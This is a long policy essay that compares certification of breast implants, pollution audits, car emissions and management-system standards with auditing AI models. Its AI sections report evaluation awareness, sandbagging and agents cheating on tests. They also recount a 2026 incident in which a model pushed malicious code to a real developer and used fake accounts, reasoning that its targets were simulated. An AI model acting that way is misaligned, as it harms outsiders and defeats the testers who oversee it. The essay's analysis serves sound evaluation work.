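Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the 1993 directive on medical devices required of a notified body.

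The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and it left the conditions for compensation to national law.

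In France the dispute was therefore about whether TÜV had such evidence. Its auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department between 2004 and 2009, and some told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was among the first steps of an audit. TÜV replied that comparing gel with implants was complicated, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It said this made sense only if they already suspected something. The Cour de cassation accepted the appeal judges' view that a year without any purchases was suspicious enough to justify a surprise visit. The judges reasoned that the visit would have uncovered the fraud and that asking NuSil about its deliveries would have confirmed it.

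French courts took ten years to reach that point. The table draws on the May 2023 judgment and on 2021 summaries from two appeal courts, the Cour d'appel de Paris and the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*).

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV did nothing wrong |
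| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturns the 2015 decision |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV is liable in a separate case; 13,456 women each get €3,000 as a first payment |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV is liable, but only for a limited period |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upholds the finding of fault from February 2021 and sends the question of compensation to Lyon |

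The judges in Aix had blamed TÜV for every CE mark since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and they thought TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory. On that reasoning, a certifier is responsible for what follows from its failure to notice a fraud, so its liability depends heavily on the date when it should have noticed.

The compensation is large compared with the likely price of an audit. In February 2023 a French court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). At that rate, 300,000 women would receive about €5 billion. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) describes two 2024 rulings in which French courts continued to hold that the certifier could be liable for failing to make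 unannounced inspections. Liability on this scale gives certifiers a reason to inspect more carefully, but it could also lead some to stop certifying risky products.

The EU replaced the 1993 directive with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took effect in May 2021. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year and arrive unannounced at least once every five years. During these unannounced visits, they must test a sample of devices. For the highest-risk devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities of materials bought match the number of devices made. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so the company would have faced at least one unannounced visit under these rules, and a comparison of quantities in 2004 would have exposed the fraud. Manufacturers must also have enough financial cover to meet patients'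 claims, which PIP did not have.

### Who should pay the auditor?

The regulation limits how long one lead auditor can work with the same manufacturer, normally to three years, but it still lets the manufacturer choose and pay its notified body. The PIP judgments concern TÜV's lack of vigilance, and a single case can't show whether auditors are more lenient when the client pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

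Since 1996 the most polluting plants in Gujarat had hired private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

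For two years, beginning with the 2009 audits, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of the plants:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
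4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old rules. Those plants' auditors did not know that this might happen.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
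| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The last row shows how much more often auditors than repeat checks found a plant within the limit. This gap fell by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust, but 59% of the repeat checks were above it.

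The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator punished large violations hardest. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution under the new ones, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the difference.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. For example, random assignment with a low fee still tempts auditors to skip measurements, and a high fee without repeat checks leaves room for bribes. The reforms did not end false reporting, as the 39% in the table shows.

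A chimney is also easier to recheck than an AI model. The engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so any large difference between their readings was suspicious. AI testers have no such common method. Repeat checks would require someone to choose a method in advance and keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested.

### Why a certifier might reveal very little

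An honest certifier can also earn more by telling buyers less. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, analysed a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods, buyers do not, and a certifier decides how much to disclose. In a broad class of such markets, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether the goods meet a minimum standard.

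Suppose products are worth between £0 and £100 to a buyer, with values spread evenly across that range. If the certifier gives every product the same mark, buyers learn nothing about quality and pay the average value, £50, for a marked product. If they also assume that an unmarked product is worthless, every maker will pay almost £50 for the mark.

Now suppose that the certifier publishes each product's exact value and charges £25. The maker of a product worth £60 sells it for £60 and keeps £35 after the fee. Without the mark it would sell for £25, the average value of products worth less than £50, so the maker buys the mark. The maker of a product worth £40 would keep £15 with the mark and gets £25 without it, so it doesn't buy. Half the makers pay, and the certifier earns an average of £12.50 per product. This is the most profitable fee under full disclosure, but the certifier earned almost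 four times as much when it revealed nothing.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything. In Gujarat, auditors instead competed on price and leniency. The effects differ because Lizzeri's certifiers choose how much to reveal but do not lie, while the auditors in Gujarat could invent their readings.

The result assumes that quality is fixed before certification. When makers can choose how much to invest in quality, they need a reward for exceeding the minimum, and *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that the certifier then has to reveal more. AI developers do choose how much to spend on safety, and a certificate that reveals only a pass gives them no reason to exceed the pass mark. Even so, bodies that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically treat the exact test results as confidential, according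 to *Coarse Grades*.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The largest American developers are about to hire auditors much as the plants in Gujarat did. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. Each company has until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place, so its auditor could start a month before those standards exist.

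The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo published the day before the accord was released, proposes instead that Congress create a clearinghouse to stand between developers and auditors. Under direct government supervision, the clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms that meet minimum standards, assign audits to them, and oversee them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. One reason the memo gives for preferring private auditors is that recent Supreme Court decisions are likely to weaken the independence of federal agencies.

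The Gujarat experiment included central payment and assignment of auditors, as well as repeat checks. A clearinghouse would probably need similar checks to find out whether its auditors were doing the work. A bigger difference is that the law in Gujarat required audits and the regulator could close a plant that did not submit one, while a developer that expects a bad report could stay out of an opt-in scheme.

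Cost is a common objection. The flat fee in Gujarat was almost twice the going rate, even without the cost of the repeat checks. Desai (2026), the head of an auditing firm, warns in *Schellman CEO* that if assessments cost too much for smaller developers, much of the market will go without them. Desai's firm sells such assessments, but the warning seems reasonable. A clearinghouse could charge according to a developer's size and the risks of its models. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, makes a related proposal to put an independent non-profit in charge of the pooled money, partly because competitors who share funds can run into antitrust law.

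Expertise may be harder to obtain. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three firms in the country can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, the clearinghouse will have few to choose from, and the same few people will repeatedly audit the same developers.

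Access is a problem whoever assigns the auditor. An auditor may need unreleased models, versions without safeguards and records of past incidents, and a developer has some reason to refuse a randomly assigned firm that recently worked for a competitor. The clearinghouse could require confidentiality and good security from the firms it accredits, but an opt-in scheme can't force a developer to hand anything over. The audit's scope also matters, even when the auditor is perfectly independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on auditing AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

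### Approving changes before the company makes them

An implant should stay as its maker designed it, but AI software can improve when its maker retrains it on new data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to require a new application for each significant change. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, so the company can make the changes in the plan without applying again. The EU's AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes that the provider planned in the original one.

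The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that marks chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them first. The approved version finds 92% of collapsed lungs. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
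|---|---|
| Changes | Retrain the software on X-rays from more hospitals, and support two named models of portable X-ray machine |
| Data | Test each new version on 400 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 600 without, none of them used in training, with radiologists deciding the right answers |
| Pass mark | The 95% confidence interval for the share of collapsed lungs found must lie entirely above 88%, and at most 10% of the other X-rays may set off a false alarm |
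| Release | Send the new version to three hospitals for a month, update the instructions for use, and restore the old version if results get worse |
| Benefits and risks | Faster treatment at more hospitals, against the risk of missing collapsed lungs on blurred portable images |

The company retrains the software and tests the new version. If the new version finds 364 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 91%, the confidence interval starts at 88.2%, and the company can release it provided it also passes the false-alarm test. With 363, the interval starts at 87.9%, and the old version stays in use. The plan does not cover a version that also detects broken ribs, or one for paramedics who work without a radiologist. Either would change what the device is for, so the company would have to apply to the FDA again.

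Under such a plan, a company that makes enough attempts may pass by luck, as with China's pass marks. If it uses the same 400 X-rays each time, it will also gradually choose versions that suit those images. A careful plan would limit attempts and regularly replace some of the X-rays.

The FDA checks the plan in advance, but the company runs the later tests and keeps the records. PIP also had an approved design and approved procedures. The FDA can inspect the records, but an independent body could go further by keeping a set of X-rays that the company never sees and testing a random fifth of updates on them. This would be equivalent to the repeat checks in Gujarat.

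In October, the British government accepted all 44 of the AI Commission's recommendations, along with its view that regulators rely too much on one-time assessments of AI devices. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, promised draft guidance on changes to such devices by December 2026 (MHRA, *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026).

The MHRA is also using its AI Airlock, a programme in which developers, regulators and healthcare organisations test methods of regulation on real products. The third phase opened for applications in October and focuses on monitoring devices after hospitals start using them. The results will inform the MHRA's guidance. The government is also considering staged authorisation, under which the NHS could use a promising tool early, under close supervision, while evidence accumulates. Patients would benefit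 sooner if the tool worked, but they would depend on hospitals to notice if it didn't, and the early complaints about PIP's implants show how long that can take.

In the United States, the FDA clears most AI devices as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, a route that often requires no trial with patients. A device can therefore do well on stored images but not be tested with patients until hospitals start using it. A company's plan for later changes builds on the original version, so weak evidence for that version also weakens the plan.

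### From an X-ray tool to a general model

The plan for the X-ray software works because the software does only one task. Radiologists can agree on whether a lung has collapsed, the company can collect 1,000 suitable images, and it is clear which mistake matters most. A general model has thousands of uses, and retraining it to write better code may also change how it answers questions about medicines.

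A developer could try to set a pass mark for each use. If it tests 200 uses after every update, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten uses will appear to have got worse even if none has. The developer can demand stronger evidence before it holds back an update, but then it will miss more of the uses that did get worse. Uses that nobody listed would not be tested, nor would new abilities that appear with the update.

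A company that builds a narrow medical product on a general model can still write a plan for that product. If a hospital buys a tool that drafts discharge letters, doctors can check whether the letters leave out a drug or invent a diagnosis. But the company depends on another firm's model. If that firm withdraws the old version at a month's notice, the company has a month to run every test in its plan on the new one. If the new version fails, the company can't go back to the old one.

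## Car emissions: Volkswagen, and AI models that recognise a test

PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they heard that an auditor was coming. Volkswagen automated this kind of deception with software in about 11 million of its diesel cars. The software recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test lasted. Some AI models can also recognise a test, so a good result may not predict how they behave afterwards.

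### How the cars recognised a laboratory

In an American emissions test, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds with the car's driving wheels on rollers while instruments analyse the exhaust. The schedule is public and the same for every car, which makes the results comparable but the test easy to recognise. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issues a certificate of conformity for one model year of a group of similar cars. Manufacturers run most of the tests themselves and pay a fee for the certificate. They must disclose any software that weakens the emission controls in some conditions, and the certificate does not cover cars that differ from those described in the application.

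Volkswagen did not disclose that its cars' software could recognise an emissions test. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test, the car runs on rollers through a known pattern of speeds while nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the engine ran with its full emission controls. Otherwise it switched to a "road calibration" that let out far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Full controls used more fuel and put more strain on the exhaust filter, and Volkswagen's engineers had not found a way to meet the American limit at the cost and fuel economy the company wanted.

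### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesels sold in the United States to be cleaner than European ones because the American limits were stricter, and it paid West Virginia University to check. In 2013 the university's researchers fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 stayed around or below the limit on most routes. Both Volkswagens had met the limit on rollers in a Californian laboratory, so broken emission controls could not explain the gap.

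The limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile. A car driven 12,000 miles a year would emit 0.84 kilograms at the limit and almost 17 kilograms at 20 times the limit. The EPA later said emissions reached up to 40 times the limit. About half a million of the cars were in the United States and 8.5 million in the European Union. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the American cars' excess emissions up to 2015 would cause about 60 early deaths.

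When the university published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled the American cars for a software update that December, but California's regulator tested updated cars and still found too much NOx. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did.

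Repeating the laboratory test would only have narrowed the margin of error around an emissions figure that was too low, without exposing Volkswagen's defeat device.

### What road tests fixed

Within days of its notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests with driving patterns they could not predict. Since September 2017, the EU has required new types of car to pass a road test of 90 to 120 minutes in town, on country roads and on motorways, with portable equipment measuring the exhaust. The EU's laboratory limit for diesels is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The law at first allowed 2.1 times as much on the road, later 1.43 times, and 1.1 times for the newest types.

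Diesel models approved just before the road test began typically emitted several times the limit on the road, while those approved under it generally come close to the limit or stay below it. But millions of older cars remained in use, and the road test covers only a limited range of conditions, such as temperature and altitude. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Volkswagen software that cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33°C, although much of Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year. Volkswagen had installed this software in some of the cars as the fix for the original cheating.

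The road test also sets no limit for carbon dioxide. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars first registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in laboratory tests. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their laboratory figure, largely because owners charged them less often than the official calculation assumed. Emissions on the road can therefore be much higher than in the laboratory without cheating.

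### Test recognition in AI

Test recognition, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness, is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. It does no harm if the system behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test, a property that cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance. A Volkswagen that recognised a laboratory test but kept its emissions controls the same would have been as clean on the road as in the laboratory.

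Two other problems, deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") and exploiting flaws in the scoring, can look similar in a test report. The refund chatbot from earlier sections shows the difference.

| Problem | What the chatbot might do | How this misleads the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Test recognition that changes behaviour | Refuse a false refund claim in the test, then pay the same claim for a live customer | The chatbot looks safer than it is in use |
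| Deliberate underperformance | Answer hacking questions wrongly although it could answer them | The chatbot looks less capable than it is |
| Exploiting the scoring | Mark a refund as paid in the database without paying it | The chatbot looks more capable than it is |

The problems can overlap, since a model may need to recognise a test before it can underperform selectively. They can also occur separately, as when an agent exploits a poorly designed scorer without any sign that it has recognised a test.

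### The July 2026 incident

Britain's AISI encountered the opposite mistake in July 2026, when a model treated real people as part of a test. AISI tests hacking ability under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that ten of 122 runs, across seven models, included actions outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 such actions. Those 17 occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

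In the worst run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. After permitted methods failed, it submitted malicious code to a software project owned by a real developer who had no connection to the exercise, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The developer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real harm. In its written reasoning, the model described its targets as simulated characters.

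*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the record of a model's work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 facts indicating that the developer was a real outsider. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a second model supplying the responses so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information, or 225 for each model. Separately, they asked the models directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

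With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. A certifier who relied on the model's answers about right and wrong would have judged it far too favourably. Five of the other six models in the main comparison showed the same gap between answers and actions, though it was smaller and depended somewhat on the wording of the question.

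Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the developer as simulated. In 90% of its answers on this point, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning".

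### Sixty per cent, then almost none

To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them several times. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
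| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Neither model attacked, but their reasoning differed. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking was easier. By the rule of three, zero attacks by Opus 5.5 in 100 different exercises is still compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 3%.

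Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but test recognition makes the improvement hard to interpret. The possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether the model respects its limits) appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Both rates were much higher for the newer models. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. The results fit either explanation, or both.

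A model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may instead attack because it expects nobody to get hurt, which would push the score the other way. Anthropic replayed a related incident of its own with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and found that the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the AISI runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% could be too high as a forecast of real use. It was still breaking the rules of the exercise, however. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) looked at the ten exercises in which it misbehaved most and found that it often attacked after reasoning about what was in scope.

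A model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it is. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of a model's ordinary work inside the company. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as simulated.

### Recognition that the model does not mention

A model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic looks for this by examining internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it works. An investigator with tools for interpreting this activity reviews each test record, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links recognition of a test to a concrete choice by the model. cheema quotes the shares of records that reached this level:

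| Model | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As Cheema objects, these figures do not show whether recognising a test made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. The share of tests recognised matters because it changes the estimated failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of 100 tests, and recognition guaranteed good behaviour in 43 of them. The one failure is then among the other 57, a rate of about 1.8%. If recognition had guaranteed good behaviour in 95 tests, the rate in the other five would be 20%, and five tests are too few for a useful estimate. This calculation also assumes that both groups of tests are equally likely to provoke misbehaviour, but testers' most dramatic scenarios may also be the easiest to recognise.

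### Agents that cheat

Cheating distorts measurements of ability as well as of safety. Hamin and Edelman described the problem for the American centre CAISI in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (December 2025). An agent that can run code or use the internet can reach a result in many ways that the tester did not intend. For example, it might find a published solution or satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. CAISI had found such cheating in its own tests and built an AI tool to search its past records for more. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

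Testers can reduce cheating by fixing the task and the scorer, but someone has to notice it first. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cases. If an agent cheats in ten of 1,000 runs and a reviewer reads 50 at random, the reviewer has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. Software can search all 1,000 runs, but it may miss some cheating and flag runs where none occurred.

An agent that cheats by finding a published answer may also have been able to solve the task. But its score is no longer evidence that it can, and a certificate based on that score would describe the wrong skill.

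### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

In both cases, the certifier sees behaviour under test and has to infer behaviour elsewhere. The Volkswagen software contained a deliberate switch that people at the company knew about, but a model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer rewards good conduct in 10,000 staged situations, each with an invented company and an obvious temptation. Training might produce good conduct in general, or only in situations that look staged. Both outcomes would earn the same reward, so the developer might not know which one it had produced.

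Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a similar cause for Mythos 5's reasoning. Training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Their evidence is indirect because AISI lacks information about how Anthropic trained the model.

The difference matters for enforcement. Regulators could require Volkswagen to disclose its software and punish it for lying. But an AI developer that had never noticed its model behaving differently under test conditions could sign a false declaration in good faith. Banning deliberate switches would still be worthwhile, since a developer could build one into a model, but the ban would not cover behaviour that arose by accident.

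Volkswagen's cars always polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, so a regulator could treat the laboratory figure as a minimum for road emissions. An AI model's test score can be wrong in either direction, because the model can behave better than usual if it recognises a safety test, or worse if it concludes that no real person is involved.

### Remedies

Unseen tasks, like those in NIST's evaluation programme, prevent a model from scoring well by remembering the answers. They do less to stop it from recognising that it is being tested, because a new question may still have the style of a test. Similarly, a car tested on rollers with a new sequence of speeds would still have had its steering wheel straight.

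More realistic settings do more to keep a model from recognising a test, but they are difficult to build. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which it put an agent into a sandbox and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a person running it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often.

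Realism can also conflict with safety. The July tests were realistic partly because they used the live internet, which allowed a model to attack a real developer. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders, but it may make the tests easier for a model to recognise.

Monitoring AI models in use is the closest equivalent to West Virginia's road tests. If a model breaks its limits in 0.1% of tests and 2% of comparable real tasks, the gap is a warning whatever caused it. But an AI monitor has to judge whether an action was wrong, which is harder than measuring exhaust gas. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of its own Mythos 5 incidents, because the model's false reasoning made the actions appear acceptable. Outsiders would also need the developer's cooperation to examine real conversations, whereas the West Virginia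 researchers could drive Volkswagen's cars without its permission. And monitoring usually detects a failure only after it has happened.

Testers can also look inside the product. Researchers later extracted the Volkswagen software and found the instructions that compared a drive with known test schedules. A neural network has no equivalent line of code, so an examiner has to infer what a pattern of internal activity means, and the inference may be wrong. But this is the only one of these remedies that can reveal that a model has recognised a test when its output doesn't mention it. It can also help measure how recognition affects behaviour. When Anthropic weakened the internal signals associated with test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated some tests in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

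## Certificates for organisations: ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organisation runs a management system for AI within a declared scope. A certifier can issue one without testing a model, so the result doesn't depend on whether a model can recognise that it is being tested, but the certificate provides little information about how any model behaves. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's security controls, and business customers often request it from software vendors. Some newer schemes combine an audit of the company with technical tests of its product.

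### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A management system consists of the policies, roles, procedures and records with which an organisation runs part of its work. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people, act on what it finds, check the results and correct its mistakes. An annex adds 38 controls on matters such as the origin of data and testing before release, according to *AI Governance and Assurance*, a webinar by the certifier BSI (Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati, 2026). The organisation selects the controls that apply to it in a Statement of Applicability (CyberSaint, *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*) and must justify leaving any out.

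Suppose the vendor of the refund chatbot from earlier sections applies for a certificate. Under the rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the audit would go roughly as follows:

1. The vendor proposes a scope, such as "development and support of customer-service chatbots at the London office". This leaves out a team in Lisbon that is building a voice assistant. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard's concept of an organisation as "quite flexible".
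2. An auditor reads the vendor's AI policy, risk assessment and Statement of Applicability, and decides whether the vendor is ready for the main audit.
3. Auditors visit the office, interview staff and examine a sample of records. They might follow one version of the chatbot from its test plan to the signature that approved its release.
4. They report their findings. If the vendor has no working process for assessing risk, that is a major nonconformity, which it must correct before it can get the certificate. A single missing signature would probably be a minor one, for which the certifier only has to accept a plan for correcting it.
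5. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years.
6. Auditors return at least once a year to check parts of the system, including any earlier findings.
7. Before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole system again.

The vendor must report major changes to its organisation or management system, but replacing the chatbot's language model need not count as one.

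In September 2025 the accreditation body UKAS was assessing 12 certifiers in addition to the first seven. That summer another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, set requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. BSI promoted it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*. The warning is reasonable, but BSI also benefits when buyers insist on accredited certifiers. It was the first certifier UKAS accredited for this work, and it sells the standard, training, pre-certification assessments and the certificate, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*.

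### A certified company releases a model that fails a test

Suppose the vendor gets its certificate and then tests version 5 of the chatbot. In 14 of 20 runs, the chatbot pays a refund because the customer falsely claims that a manager has approved it. The vendor's procedure allows the head of product to accept any risk that remains after testing. She notes that no refund can exceed £50, accepts the risk and releases the new version. At that rate, a shop that receives 100 such claims a month, averaging £40 each, would lose about £2,800 a month.

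At the next audit, the auditor finds a test plan, a result, a risk assessment and an authorised signature, all in line with the vendor's procedure. The vendor sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a failed test does not by itself breach the standard. A good auditor might ask whether the head of product had considered the shops' losses as well as the vendor's. If she had, and had written down her reasons, the auditor would have little to object to.

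The auditor could also miss a real breach. If the vendor released 20 versions in a year and skipped the tests for one of them, an auditor who picked four releases at random would have an 80% chance of missing it. The auditor also wouldn't examine the Lisbon team's voice assistant.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, as BSI (2026) explained in a July webinar. This is because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for designing and checking each system, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's processes and lets the organisation choose its controls.

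ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified companies from using the certifier's mark in a way that suggests their products are certified, but companies can still suggest this in words. In BSI's March webinar, Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati showed a testimonial from Tonic Easy Medical, a medical company whose quality manager said the certificate means "physicians can trust the system to provide guidance that is reliable". An audit of a management system does not establish that the guidance is reliable.

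### SOC 2 reports

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for SOC 2. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. An independent accounting firm examines the company's controls and gives a favourable, qualified or adverse opinion on them. The firm issues a report rather than a certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The report has no expiry date, but customers usually want a new one every year.

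A SOC 2 Type 1 report assesses whether an organisation's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, commonly three to 12 months.

Suppose the chatbot vendor has a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to its software. For a Type 1 report dated 31 March, the accountant might read the rule and look at how the approval system works. For a Type 2 report covering April to September, the accountant might check 25 of the changes made in those months and find two without an approval. The report would list the two exceptions, so the shop could ask what happened, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not show the auditor's findings. However, companies normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers and others who have a reason to see them, often under a confidentiality agreement.

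Without security controls on who can change the chatbot's instructions, a careless or dishonest employee at the vendor could raise the refund limit. A SOC 2 report can show whether the vendor prevents this, but accountants don't normally test whether a dishonest customer can deceive the chatbot.

### The allegations against Delve

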